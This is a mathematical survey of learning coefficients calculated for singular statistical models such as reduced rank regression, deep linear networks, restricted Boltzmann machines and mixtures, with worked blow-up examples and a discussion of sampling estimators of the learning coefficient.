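# Learning coefficients of specific singular models calculated by Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators

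## What the learning coefficient measures and how it is calculated

The learning coefficient λ of a statistical model is a positive rational number. It determines how fast the model's Bayesian predictions approach the true distribution as data accumulate, and the size of the complexity penalty in the marginal likelihood. In a regular model with d parameters, λ equals d/2. In models with hidden units, hidden states or matrix factors, it is usually smaller, and calculating it requires algebraic geometry, where it is called the real log canonical threshold (RLCT).

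Sumio Watanabe of the Tokyo Institute of Technology established the connection in the late 1990s, and his *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* contains an early short proof. He and his collaborators have since worked through a series of models. The reference list of his 2022 review, *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, includes work by Keisuke Yamazaki on mixtures (2003) and on hidden Markov models and Boltzmann machines (2005); by Miki Aoyagi on reduced rank regression (2005) and the restricted Boltzmann machine (2010); and by Naoki Hayashi on non-negative matrix factorisation (2017) and latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model (2021).

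### Definitions

Suppose n observations come independently from a true distribution q(x). A model p(x|w) has a parameter w with d components and a prior φ(w). The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the model,

K(w) = ∫ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x|w) ) dx,

is zero exactly where the model reproduces the truth. In a regular model this happens at a single parameter, and K has the shape of a bowl there: its matrix of second derivatives, the Fisher information matrix, is invertible. A model is singular if different parameters can give the same distribution, or if that matrix is not invertible. Take a network with one hidden unit, y = a tanh(bx) plus noise, and suppose the true function is zero. Every parameter with a = 0 or b = 0 is then correct. The true parameters form two crossing lines, and no bowl approximates K at the crossing.

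Two quantities describe Bayesian learning in such a model. The free energy F is minus the log of the marginal likelihood, F = −log ∫ ∏ p(Xᵢ|w) φ(w) dw; older papers call it stochastic complexity. The generalisation error G is the divergence from the truth to the predictive distribution, which averages p(x|w) over the posterior. With S for the entropy of the true distribution, Watanabe's theorem gives, on average over data sets,

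E[F] = nS + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

E[G] = λ/n + smaller terms.

The integer m, between 1 and d, is the multiplicity. The same λ appears in both formulas because one more observation raises E[F] by S + E[G], and log(n + 1) − log n is about 1/n. Subtracting the expansion of E[F] at n from the one at n + 1 does not quite prove the second formula, which Watanabe (2006) states as a separate theorem in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, with an extra condition on how large the log-likelihood ratio can become.

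A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the expansion of F contains the (d/2) log n term of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). A singular model with a positive prior has λ ≤ d/2, and λ is often much smaller than d/2. For a network with two tanh units and four parameters, Watanabe found λ = 2/3 when the true function is zero, compared with d/2 = 2.

The difference is visible at modest sample sizes. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, simulated the marginal likelihood of a three-parameter mixture of two normal distributions for sample sizes n between 50 and 100. They plotted twice its logarithm, relative to the true likelihood, against log n, so the slope should be −2λ. The slope was −2.98 when the true distribution had two components and −1.62 when it had one, close to the theoretical values of −3 and −1.5.

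### From the zeta function to λ

For large n, the factor exp(−nK(w)) is negligible unless K(w) is about 1/n or less. The marginal likelihood therefore depends on how much prior volume lies close to the true parameters. Watanabe shows that the volume of the set where K(w) < ε shrinks in proportion to ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1). Setting ε = 1/n and taking the negative logarithm gives λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

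To extract λ and m from K, one studies the zeta function of the model,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

The integral converges when z has positive real part, and it extends to the whole complex plane apart from poles at negative rational numbers. The largest pole is −λ, and its order is m.

Heisuke Hironaka's theorem of 1964 on resolution of singularities makes the poles readable. For any analytic K there is a change of coordinates w = g(u), one-to-one away from the zeros of K, after which K is locally just a product of powers. A finite number of coordinate patches, or charts, is enough, and in each of them

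K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d),

φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|, with b(u) > 0.

Here |g′(u)| is the Jacobian, the factor by which g stretches volume. The zeta function now breaks up into integrals in one variable, and ∫₀¹ u^(2kz+h) du = 1/(2kz + h + 1) has its pole at z = −(h + 1)/(2k). So

λ = min (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ)

over all coordinates with kⱼ > 0 in all charts, and m is the largest number of coordinates in a single chart that attain the minimum. Many different resolutions exist for the same K, but they all give the same λ and m.

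The basic step of a resolution is the blow-up, which rewrites some coordinates as a common factor times ratios. Take K = a² + b², the regular case with two parameters. Where |b| ≤ |a|, put a = u and b = uv. Then K = u²(1 + v²) and the Jacobian is |u|. The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it does not affect the poles. The coordinate u has 2k = 2 and h = 1, which gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The chart for |a| ≤ |b| gives the same value by symmetry, so λ = 1 = d/2 and m = 1. Polar coordinates give the same λ, and Graziani (2026) uses them in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* on a sum of r squares, for which λ = r/2.

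The function K = a²b² is, up to constant factors, the divergence of the single tanh unit above. It is already a product of powers, so no blow-up is needed. Both coordinates have 2k = 2 and h = 0, so each gives 1/2, and therefore λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Direct integration over the unit square confirms this, giving ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1)², which has a double pole at −1/2. The free energy of this model grows like ½ log n − log log n, compared with log n for a regular model with two parameters.

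### Rules for simplifying K

The divergence of a real model is seldom a polynomial, let alone a tidy one. The usual procedure is to replace it by a simpler function with the same λ and then blow up. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, collects and proves the rules that permit this. (Lin's threshold for a list of functions, like Graziani's, is 2λ, which is easy to trip over when comparing papers.)

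- If K and H stay within constant factors of each other near the true parameters, they share λ and m, because the volumes where they fall below ε shrink at the same rate. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, uses this for regression: if the error of the fitted function is a polynomial in the inputs, the sum of its squared coefficients can stand in for K.
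- Two sums of squares share λ if the functions inside them generate the same ideal, meaning that each function in one list is a combination, with analytic coefficients, of those in the other. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then bounds each sum by a constant times the other.
- If K ≤ cH for some constant c, then λ for K is at most λ for H, since the set where H is small sits inside the set where K is small. Replacing K by something larger and easier therefore yields an upper bound. The inequality λ ≤ d/2 is a case of this: near a true parameter w₀, K is at most a constant times |w − w₀|².
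- For a sum K₁(x) + K₂(y) in separate variables the coefficients add, because the integral of exp(−nK₁ − nK₂) factors into two. The multiplicity is m₁ + m₂ − 1.
- For a product K₁(x)K₂(y) the zeta functions multiply, so λ is the smaller of the two coefficients. In a tie the multiplicities add, as they did for a²b².
- The global λ is the smallest local learning coefficient, the value calculated near one true parameter. Finitely many small neighbourhoods cover the true parameters, the zeta function is a sum over them, and its largest pole is the largest found in any neighbourhood.

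By the last rule, a calculation at a single parameter gives only an upper bound on the global learning coefficient. Finding the parameter with the smallest local value is itself difficult, as Lin remarks. For homogeneous polynomials, however, the local value at the origin equals the global one, a result of Aoyagi's that Drton, Gross, Kosta and colleagues (2025) use in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*.

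### Why each model needs its own proof

Hironaka's procedure ends after finitely many blow-ups for any one polynomial. But a model is a family of polynomials, one for each number of hidden units, input size and true distribution, and a formula has to cover them all, so running the procedure on a computer is not enough. It is also unclear in advance whether a particular scheme of blow-ups will resolve a particular polynomial. *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2023) addresses this problem for one class of polynomials.

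Aoyagi names two further obstacles. The singularities are not isolated points, so the standard results for isolated singularities do not apply. The main shortcut, the Newton polygon (Newton polyhedron in more than two variables), also usually fails. To use it, one plots the exponents of the monomials in K, fills in everything above and to the right of them, takes the convex hull, and finds where the diagonal enters the region. If it enters at (δ, δ), the estimate is λ = 1/δ. For K = (a − b)², the diagonal enters at (1, 1), so the estimate is λ = 1. The true value is λ = 1/2, because K is the square of a single coordinate, a − b. When terms can cancel like this, the polygon gives only an upper bound on λ.

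Finding a pole does not show that it is the largest. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) treats a small neural network with K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, and resolving K takes four charts. In the first two, every coordinate with a positive exponent in K gives 1. The third substitutes c = ab(bv − 1), with v as the new coordinate, and turns K into a²b⁴(1 + v²) with Jacobian |ab²|, so the coordinate b gives (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. The fourth chart also gives 3/4, so λ = 3/4. The first two charts alone prove only that λ ≤ 1. Upper bounds are much more common than exact values because a bound needs only one good chart, while an exact value needs every chart at every true parameter.

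*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm for models with two parameters. It computes the local λ at the origin exactly for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. The algorithm builds on Alexander Varchenko's 1976 method, which shifts one variable by a power series in the other until the Newton polygon gives the correct λ. If the series is infinite, Varchenko's method never stops. The paper shows that a finite part of the series is always enough, and that the algorithm finishes in fewer than (d_y + ½)d_x rounds, where d_x and d_y are the degrees of the polynomial in x and y.

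The algorithm is limited to two variables. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no algorithm for three or more that avoids a full resolution. Such algorithms do exist over the complex numbers, where the threshold is, up to sign, the largest root of an auxiliary polynomial. In the real case, −λ is also a root of that polynomial but need not be the largest, and nobody knows how to tell which root it is. The two-variable algorithm also requires a polynomial that matches K up to constant factors. A matrix factorisation or hidden Markov model of any useful size has far more than two parameters, so hand proofs are still the only way to get general formulas.

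### Assumptions and uses

All the calculated values assume that the observations are independent, that the model can express the true distribution exactly, with a known rank or number of components or hidden units, and that the size of the model stays fixed as the sample size n goes to infinity. Watanabe notes that the free energy can behave differently if the true distribution lies outside a singular model.

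The prior has to be positive at the true parameters where the minimum occurs. Its exact shape does not otherwise affect λ, but zeros in the prior can. Jeffreys' prior, for example, vanishes at singularities, and with it λ is at least d/2. The boundary of the parameter space can also change λ. Lin integrates xy² over two triangles that meet the origin from different sides and gets a coefficient of 2/3 for one and 1/2 for the other.

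λ depends on the unknown truth, which makes model selection awkward because the penalty for a model with too many components depends on the number of components to be found. Plugging in an estimate of the truth does not help, since λ jumps as the truth changes. The singular Bayesian information criterion (sBIC) of Drton and Plummer uses a table of λ and m for each candidate model paired with each smaller model inside it. It averages the resulting approximations to the marginal likelihood with weights that depend on the data, and solves for the averages from the smallest model upwards. Upper bounds can fill the table where exact values are missing.

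The other use is to check the sampling methods that estimate λ in networks too large for λ to be calculated algebraically. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues tested two-parameter networks that repeat the same weights in every layer and use squaring as the activation function. The exact λ falls from 3/4 with one layer to 3/124 with five. Estimates from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent, were too low at every depth, by 9.7% with one layer and 75.2% with five. Such estimates are sensitive to the settings used, and the test used only one choice of settings.

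## Exact values for linear networks and restricted Boltzmann machines

The most complete results are for products of matrices. Aoyagi and Watanabe solved the case of two matrices in 2005, and Aoyagi extended the solution to any number of matrices in 2024. For restricted Boltzmann machines, exact values are known only for some sizes and some true distributions.

### Two matrices: reduced rank regression

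Reduced rank regression is linear regression in which the matrix of coefficients may have rank at most H. The same model describes a neural network with N inputs, M outputs and one hidden layer of H linear units:

y = ABx + Gaussian noise,

where A is an M × H matrix and B is H × N. The truth is a product A₀B₀ of rank r ≤ H. With noise of unit variance, K is half the average of |(AB − A₀B₀)x|² over the inputs x. If the inputs vary in every direction, this average stays within constant factors of ‖AB − A₀B₀‖², the sum of the squared entries of the error matrix. So λ depends only on M, N, H and r.

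Hayashi, Maeda and Esaki (2026) restate Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula in *Singularities of Non-negative Matrix Factorization and their application to Bayesian inference*. The formula has four cases, and the first splits by parity. The multiplicities below follow from Aoyagi's later formula for deep networks.

| Condition | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| M + r ≤ N + H, N + r ≤ M + H and H + r ≤ M + N; M + N + H + r even | [2(H + r)(M + N) − (M − N)² − (H + r)²]/8 | 1 |
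| The same three inequalities; M + N + H + r odd | [2(H + r)(M + N) − (M − N)² − (H + r)² + 1]/8 | 2 |
| M + r > N + H | (HN − Hr + Mr)/2 | 1 |
| N + r > M + H | (HM − Hr + Nr)/2 | 1 |
| H + r > M + N | MN/2 | 1 |

The last three rows are easiest to understand for r = 0. If M is very large, setting B = 0 and leaving A free makes the product zero while fixing the fewest parameters. This fixes HN parameters, each of which adds 1/2 to λ. If N is very large, A and B swap roles. If H is very large, the model behaves like ordinary regression with MN free coefficients. In the first row, no size dominates, and both A and B lose rank.

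A nonzero true rank adds no real difficulty, because of the identity

λ(M, N, H, r) = r(M + N − r)/2 + λ(M − r, N − r, H − r, 0).

To see why, we can take a true parameter at which A and B both have rank r. Small changes X in A and Y in B change the product by XB + AY, to first order. Hayashi and colleagues show that this linear map has rank Mb + Na − ab when A has rank a and B has rank b. With a = b = r, this gives r(M + N − r) independent coordinates, each of which adds a squared term to K and 1/2 to λ. The remaining part is the product of an (M − r) × (H − r) matrix and an (H − r) × (N − r) matrix, and its true value is zero. Substitution confirms the identity in every row of the table.

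If H = r, then λ = r(M + N − r)/2, which is half the dimension of the set of M × N matrices of rank r. The model has H² redundant parameters in this case, which do not contribute to λ, because one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between A and B without changing the product.

The smallest case that requires a blow-up of matrices has two 2 × 2 matrices, A and B, and a true product of zero, so d = 8 and K = ‖AB‖².

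1. Blow up A: write A = uA′, where one entry of A′ is 1. The Jacobian is |u|³ and K gains a factor u², so u gives the candidate (3 + 1)/2 = 2.
2. Use the entry 1 to clear its row and column. Invertible changes of coordinates turn A′ into a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and s, and replace B by a matrix with entries b₁, b₂ in the first row and b₃, b₄ in the second.
3. Up to constant factors, K is now u²[b₁² + b₂² + s²(b₃² + b₄²)].
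4. In the bracket, b₁ and b₂ contribute 1. The product s²(b₃² + b₄²) contributes the smaller of 1/2 and 1. The bracket therefore gives 3/2, which is below the 2 from step 1.

So λ = 3/2 and m = 1, compared with d/2 = 4. The identity then gives the values for the other true ranks. For r = 1, λ = 3/2 + 1/2 = 2, where the 1/2 comes from a²b², the squared product of two scalars, which also gives m = 2. For r = 2, λ = 2 and m = 1.

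These are global values, and local ones can be higher. Near a parameter with A invertible and B = 0, K is comparable to the sum of the squares of B's four entries, so the local learning coefficient there is 2 instead of the global value of 3/2.

### Any number of matrices: deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies L matrices, so a single matrix can express any function the network can, but the network's parameter space is far more complicated. Let H₁, …, H_(L+1) be the widths of its layers from output to input, let r be the rank of the true product, and let Δᵢ = Hᵢ − r be the excess width of layer i.

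Only the narrow layers enter the main part of the formula. To find them, sort the excess widths in increasing order. The one in position ℓ + 1 counts as long as ℓ times its value is no larger than the sum of all the excess widths up to and including it. Let ℓ + 1 now be the number of layers that count, S the sum of their excess widths and Q the sum of their squares. Round S/ℓ up to a whole number q, and set a = S − (q − 1)ℓ. Then, in the form that Aoyagi gave in 2025,

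λ = r(H₁ + H_(L+1) − r)/2 + [S²/ℓ + a(ℓ − a)/ℓ − Q]/4,

m = a(ℓ − a) + 1.

If the true rank equals the narrowest width, some Δ is zero, the bracketed expression vanishes, and m = 1. Adding a bias to every layer increases λ by only half the number of outputs, because the output bias absorbs all the others.

For a network with layer widths 7, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 13 and true product zero, the formula uses only the four smallest widths, because 3 × 9 = 27 is below 7 + 7 + 8 + 9 = 31, while 4 × 12 = 48 exceeds 31 + 12 = 43. With ℓ = 3, S = 31, Q = 243, q = 11 and a = 1, it gives λ = 39/2 and m = 3. With the layers in this order, the network has d = 441 parameters, so d/2 is 220.5. Widening the two widest layers would raise d without changing λ.

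Let every layer be a 2 × 2 matrix, again with true product zero. For L ≥ 2, all widths enter the formula, so ℓ = L, S = 2(L + 1), Q = 4(L + 1) and a = 2. The bracket simplifies to 6, so λ = 3/2 at every depth from two layers on. The number of parameters is 4L, and m = 2L − 3. With ten layers, there are 40 parameters, λ = 3/2 and m = 17. Adding layers beyond the second therefore doesn't change the log n term of the free energy, but slightly lowers the free energy through the log log n term.

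Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map*, explain where these numbers come from. They study the set of all matrix tuples with a given product and calculate its codimension, the number of dimensions by which it falls short of the full parameter space. For deep linear networks, λ is exactly half the codimension. For a general model, half the codimension is only an upper bound. They call these networks "mildly singular" for this reason. The proof compares their codimension with Aoyagi's formula, so it depends on Aoyagi's calculation and is not a second derivation of λ. (Their restatement of m omits the + 1. Without it, two 2 × 2 matrices would have m = 0, which is impossible for the order of a pole.)

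In the 2 × 2 example, the largest part of the solution set consists of pairs of rank-one matrices. Choosing A takes three parameters, and choosing B so that A sends its columns to zero takes two more. This part therefore has dimension 5 in an 8-dimensional parameter space, so its codimension is 3, and half of that is 3/2.

The codimension also explains why λ eventually stops decreasing as layers are added. Suppose all widths equal d and the true product is zero. The layers together must then eliminate d independent directions. If layer i eliminates eᵢ of them, the codimension is (d² + Σeᵢ²)/2, which is smallest when the eᵢ are as equal as possible. With d or more layers, no layer needs to eliminate more than one direction, so λ stays at d(d + 1)/4. For width 100, λ is 5,000 with one layer, 3,750 with two, and 2,525 with 100 or more. Aoyagi describes λ as decreasing with depth and counts this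 among the reasons why deep linear networks learn well, but when the widths are equal, λ stops decreasing at d layers.

The parity term has the same origin. When there are two matrices and the sum M + N + H + r is odd, the ideal split of the lost rank between A and B is a half-integer. Rounding it to a whole number raises the codimension by 1/4 and λ by 1/8.

Aoyagi's 2025 paper also treats rectified linear units (ReLU), which output max(0, z). A network of these units is linear on any region of inputs where the set of active units stays the same. The theorem discards hidden units that are off for all inputs and divides the rest into groups. λ is the sum of the groups' two-matrix values, computed with one extra input for the bias, and m − 1 is likewise a sum over the groups. The theorem covers only one hidden layer, and the value of λ is local because it depends on which units are active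 at the chosen parameter.

### Deep linear networks as a test of sampling estimates

The deep linear formula soon found a practical use. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, propose an estimator for networks that are too complicated for algebra. It starts at a trained parameter w* and takes noisy gradient steps, with a weak pull back towards w*. It then measures how far the loss rises on average:

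estimate of λ = (n / log n) × (average loss along the walk − loss at w*).

In a highly singular region many directions leave the loss almost unchanged, so the rise is small and the estimate is low.

At first, the method recovered known values only in models with two parameters. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) then compared its estimates with Aoyagi's formula on 545 random deep linear networks, in six groups from about a thousand to 100 million parameters. The smallest networks had 2 to 5 layers with widths of 5 to 50, and the largest had 2 to 40 layers with widths of 500 to 3,000. Each weight matrix had a 50% chance of being reduced to a random rank, which made the true parameters more singular. The training sets had 100,000 or a million examples, and the true network computed their outputs without added noise.

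The estimates follow the theoretical values closely across the whole range, whether computed at the true parameter or at one found by ordinary training. Both papers show this only in plots, and neither gives an average error. Furman and Lau tuned the sampler separately for each size group, and some runs diverged.

Lau and colleagues apply the estimator to transformers, the networks behind current language models, and other researchers have used it to detect stages in how transformers train. Nobody has an exact λ for a transformer, so deep linear networks are the closest large models on which anyone can check the method. The tests also produced advice that applies to transformers. The step size is the most important setting, and a standard measure of numerical error indicates whether it is too large, even when λ is unknown.

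Some evidence also supports using estimates of the learning coefficient to follow changes during training. Furman and Lau trained deep linear networks from small initial weights, where the rank of the product of the weight matrices rises in steps. The estimate rose from each step to the next.

Still, success on deep linear networks is weak evidence of accuracy on transformers, mainly because deep linear networks are only mildly singular. Such estimates came out far too low for the repeated-weight networks of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, which are much more degenerate. The λ of those networks falls well below 1/2, the smallest value that half a codimension can take. Nobody knows whether a transformer is more like a deep linear network or a repeated-weight network.

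The comparison is also imperfect because the estimator is for the local learning coefficient at one parameter, whereas Aoyagi's formula gives the global minimum. Lau and colleagues expect the two to be close in deep linear networks but say they do not know this. The two values differ in the 2 × 2 example, where the local coefficient is 2 at an invertible A and B = 0, while the global one is 3/2. The random design can produce such parameters because it lowers the rank of some matrices and not others, and even a perfect estimator would give a value off the theoretical line there.

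A trained transformer may also not be at a minimum of the expected loss, in which case the estimate can be negative. For ResNet18, an image network, Lau and colleagues write that the estimates "cannot be calibrated", and they compare only values obtained under shared settings. Furman and Lau tested a small ReLU network, where the estimates agreed with those of a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step. This shows that using only part of the data at each step does little harm, but both samplers could be wrong in the same way. Furman and Lau conclude that accuracy on nonlinear networks will remain unknown until someone derives exact values for them. Aoyagi's formula for ReLU networks with one hidden layer would allow a first test.

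### Restricted Boltzmann machines

A restricted Boltzmann machine is a probability model for binary data. It has M visible units xᵢ and N hidden units yⱼ, each equal to 1 or −1, and a weight aᵢⱼ between each visible unit and each hidden unit. Without bias terms, the probability of a joint state is proportional to exp(Σ aᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ). Yamazaki and Watanabe published upper bounds on λ for this model in 2005. Aoyagi's *Stochastic Complexity and Generalization Error of a Restricted Boltzmann Machine* (2010) gave exact values for several cases.

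The first step replaces K by polynomials. Put bᵢⱼ = tanh aᵢⱼ and sum over the hidden units. The probability of a visible state x is then proportional to

∏ⱼ [∏ᵢ(1 + bᵢⱼxᵢ) + ∏ᵢ(1 − bᵢⱼxᵢ)].

Terms with an odd number of x's cancel, leaving one coefficient for each even-sized set of visible units. Each coefficient is a polynomial in the b's. After normalisation, 2^(M−1) − 1 coefficients are free, and K is comparable to the sum of their squared errors. For M = 2 and N = 1 with zero true weights, K is comparable to b₁²b₂², so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, as for the single tanh unit.

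**Zero true weights.** Near zero, the coefficient for visible units i and j is approximately Σₖ bᵢₖbⱼₖ. Aoyagi blows up all MN weights at once. K gains a factor u⁴ and the Jacobian is |u|^(MN−1), so the first candidate is MN/4. In the chart where b₁₁ becomes 1, the sums that involve visible unit 1 can serve as new coordinates. The other sums keep their old form, with one visible and one hidden unit fewer, and the procedure repeats. The successive candidates simplify to

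[MN + j(M − N − 1)]/4, for j = 0, 1, …, N.

If M > N + 1, the candidates increase, so the first is the smallest, and λ = MN/4 with m = 1. If M = N + 1, all N + 1 candidates are equal, so λ is still MN/4 but m = M. In both cases λ is half of d/2. This result requires more visible than hidden units, which Aoyagi notes is usually the case in applications.

For M ≤ N the candidates no longer settle the matter, and Aoyagi's proof gives bounds:

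M(M − 1)/4 ≤ λ ≤ [2N + (M − 1)(M − 2)]/4.

The lower bound comes from keeping only the coefficients for pairs of visible units, since dropping squares from K cannot raise λ. The upper bound comes from a single chart. The two bounds differ by (N − M + 1)/2, so they are close when the layers are similar in size. With ten units in each layer, λ lies between 22.5 and 23, compared with d/2 = 50.

**Three visible units.** For small M, Aoyagi uses a different method that also handles nonzero true weights. Adding a hidden unit multiplies the list of coefficients by a matrix that depends only on that unit's weights. The matrices for different hidden units have the same eigenvectors, whose entries are 1 and −1, so one change of basis diagonalizes them all. The eigenvalues are half the bracketed factors in the formula for the visible probabilities. The change of basis turns a product of large matrices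 into products of numbers, and Aoyagi can then separate the weights of one hidden unit from the rest before the blow-up.

For M = 3 and N ≥ 2, λ = 3/2 for every true distribution in the model. This equals the value for a regular model with three parameters, and the number of free coefficients is also three. Unlike λ, the multiplicity depends on the true distribution. For N = 2, it is 3 if all true weights are zero.

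With one hidden unit, λ is 3/4 if all three true weights are zero and 3/2 if none are. The printed theorem gives 1/2 if one or two are zero, but this appears to be an error. The proof reduces K to the squared errors of b₁b₂, b₁b₃ and b₂b₃.

- If only b₁ is nonzero, these are comparable to b₂² + b₃², and λ = 1.
- If b₁ and b₂ are nonzero, the conditions are that b₁b₂ has its true value and b₃ = 0. These are two independent conditions, so again λ = 1.

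Both values are local, as are all those in the theorem. In the first case the global value is lower, because a single nonzero weight gives the same uniform distribution as setting all weights to zero, where the local value is 3/4.

**Other true distributions.** Suppose N₀ of the hidden units have at least one nonzero true weight. If M > N − N₀, Aoyagi proves

M(N − N₀)/4 ≤ λ ≤ M(N − N₀)/4 + MN₀/2.

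The interval widens by M/2 with each such hidden unit, so it gives little information when most hidden units are in use. The printed lower bound cannot be right for M ≤ N − N₀. For example, with M = 3, N = 4 and N₀ = 1, it gives 3, but the exact value is 3/2.

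## Upper bounds for mixtures, hidden Markov models and nonlinear networks

For mixtures, hidden Markov models and networks with nonlinear units, most published results are upper bounds. Yamazaki and Watanabe obtained the early bounds by replacing K with a larger function and then finding one good chart. Exact values are known mainly for one-dimensional cases.

### Bayesian networks and mixtures

Yamazaki and Watanabe (2012), in *Stochastic Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, give a full proof for one family of models. (They first presented the paper in 2003.) The network has L hidden nodes, which are independent of one another, and the observed variables may depend on all of them. Hidden node k has T_k states in the model and S_k in the truth, with S_k = 1 if the truth does not use that node. Each combination of hidden states has its own distribution over the observed variables, with M parameters.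 Then

λ ≤ ½[M·S₁S₂⋯S_L + Σ(S_k − 1)] + Σ(T_k − S_k).

The first part of the bound is half the number of parameters in a network of the true size. The second adds 1 for each surplus state, however many parameters come with it. For example, with ten hidden nodes of two states each, M = 10, and a true distribution with no hidden structure, the model has 10,250 parameters, so d/2 is 5,125, but λ is at most 15.

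A mixture is the case of a single hidden node, whose state is the component that produced the observation. With H components in the model and H0 in the truth,

λ ≤ (M·H0 + H0 − 1)/2 + (H − H0).

For M = 10, H0 = 1 and H = 3 the bound is 5 + 2 = 7, compared with d/2 = 16.

The proof is easiest to follow for the mixture. Let aᵢ be the weight of component i and bᵢ its parameters, with stars marking the true values.

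1. Pair each true component with one model component, and put all the surplus components together with the first pair. The log-sum inequality, (Σdᵢ) log(Σdᵢ/Σeᵢ) ≤ Σdᵢ log(dᵢ/eᵢ) for positive numbers, then bounds K by a sum with one term per true component.
2. The first of these terms still has a sum inside the logarithm. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. So a surplus component now enters only through its weight aᵢ times the divergence from the first true component to component i.
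3. This gives K ≤ K₁ + K₂. K₁ is the divergence of a regular model with M·H0 + H0 − 1 parameters, and contributes half that number. K₂ is linear in the surplus weights.
4. Blow up the surplus weights by writing them as a common factor u times ratios. K₂ gains a factor u and the Jacobian is u^(H−H0−1), so u gives the candidate H − H0.

A surplus weight aᵢ adds 1 to the upper bound here because it enters K₂ linearly. It must stay below ε, which restricts it to a fraction ε of the volume. If it entered as a square, it could be as large as √ε and would add 1/2.

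The result is a bound rather than an exact value because K₁ + K₂ may be much larger than K, and because step 4 finds one pole of the zeta function of K₂ without showing that it is the largest.

### Merging surplus components

A mixture with a surplus component can still match the true distribution if that component's weight is zero or its parameters equal those of a true component. In step 2, the surplus term is comparable to aᵢ|bᵢ − b₁*|². By the rule for products, it contributes the smaller of 1, from the weight, and M/2, from the M parameters. The parameters therefore give the smaller value when M = 1, and the two values are equal when M = 2.

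This agrees with the theorem in Yamazaki and Watanabe's separate 2003 paper on mixtures. *Variational Bayesian Stochastic Complexity of Mixture Models*, by Kazuho Watanabe and Sumio Watanabe, restates that theorem as λ ≤ (H + H0 − 1)/2 for M = 1 and as the network bound for M ≥ 2. The separate bound for M = 1 matters because the network theorem gives H − 1/2 in that case, which is just d/2.

Later work lowered the cost of removing a component from 1 to 1/2. Near the true parameters at which the surplus weights are zero, K is at most a constant times the average of (p/q − 1)², where p is the model and q the truth. The difference p − q is linear in the surplus weights, so its square is quadratic in them. With a uniform prior on the weights, Yamazaki (2012), in *Asymptotic Accuracy of Bayes Estimation for Latent Variables with Redundancy*, obtains

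λ ≤ (M·H0 + H − 1)/2.

*Stochastic Complexities of Gaussian Mixtures in Variational Bayesian Approximation* (Watanabe and Watanabe, 2006) quotes the same bound for normal mixtures and credits it to a 2004 report. In the example with M = 10, the bound lowers the value from 7 to 6.

Yamazaki also calculates the exact learning coefficient for data that come with their component labels. With a uniform prior, it equals the older bound, which is 7 in the example. The log-sum inequality in effect compares labelled data, and a stray label is much easier to detect than a slight change in the distribution of x.

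For normal components with known variance and a single true component, one can check that 6 is exact. Put the true mean at zero. Because the weights cannot be negative, the quantity Σaᵢ|bᵢ|² controls all moments of order two and higher, and K is comparable to

|Σaᵢbᵢ|² + (Σaᵢ|bᵢ|²)².

At least one component has a weight well above zero, so the first sum can replace that component's mean as a coordinate, and it contributes M/2. Each of the other H − 1 components contributes the smaller of 1/2 and M/4. For M = 10 and H = 3, the total is 5 + 1 = 6.

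For M = 1 and H = 2 the same formula gives 3/4. Yamazaki gets this value for a mixture of two binomial distributions when the true distribution is a single binomial. In that case K reduces to c² + a²b⁴, where a is the surplus weight, b the position of the surplus component and c the error in the mean. Apart from a shift of c, this is the polynomial from Watanabe's small neural network, which also had λ = 3/4. Both general bounds give 1 in this case, and d/2 is 3/2.

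The prior on the weights can change the answer. A common choice is the Dirichlet prior, which is proportional to the product of the weights raised to the power η − 1; η = 1 is the uniform prior. In the binomial example Yamazaki finds

- λ = (1 + η)/2 for η ≤ 1/2, where the posterior removes one component;
- λ = 3/4 for η > 1/2, where it keeps both components and gives them the same parameter.

At η = 1/2 the two candidates tie and m = 2.

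For normal mixtures, K is not always analytic, so Hironaka's theorem does not apply to it directly. In Yamazaki's example, the true distribution is a standard normal and the model adds a second normal with mean 2 and weight a. The expansion of K in powers of a does not converge for any a > 0. Comparing K with a polynomial, as above, avoids this problem.

A loose upper bound on λ can make an approximation look more accurate than it is. Variational Bayes approximates the posterior by treating the labels and the parameters as independent. With a uniform prior, Watanabe and Watanabe's coefficient for its free energy is (M·H0 + H0 − 1)/2 + (H − H0), which equals the older bound on λ for M ≥ 2. In the paper on general mixtures, they took this as a sign that the approximation is close to true Bayesian learning. The sharper bound in the 2006 paper implies that the variational coefficient exceeds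 λ by at least (H − H0)/2. That paper also tested the variational coefficient on simulated data with H0 = 2, up to five components, and 1 or 10 dimensions. The estimates agreed with the formula for the variational free energy, but they are not evidence about λ.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model is a mixture over time, in which a hidden state changes from step to step according to a matrix of transition probabilities and each state has its own output distribution. Yamazaki and Watanabe (2003) applied the algebraic method to this model in *Stochastic complexities of hidden Markov models*, and a longer paper followed in *Neurocomputing* in 2005. The bounds below are derived by adapting the mixture arguments to hidden Markov models, not quoted from their theorem.

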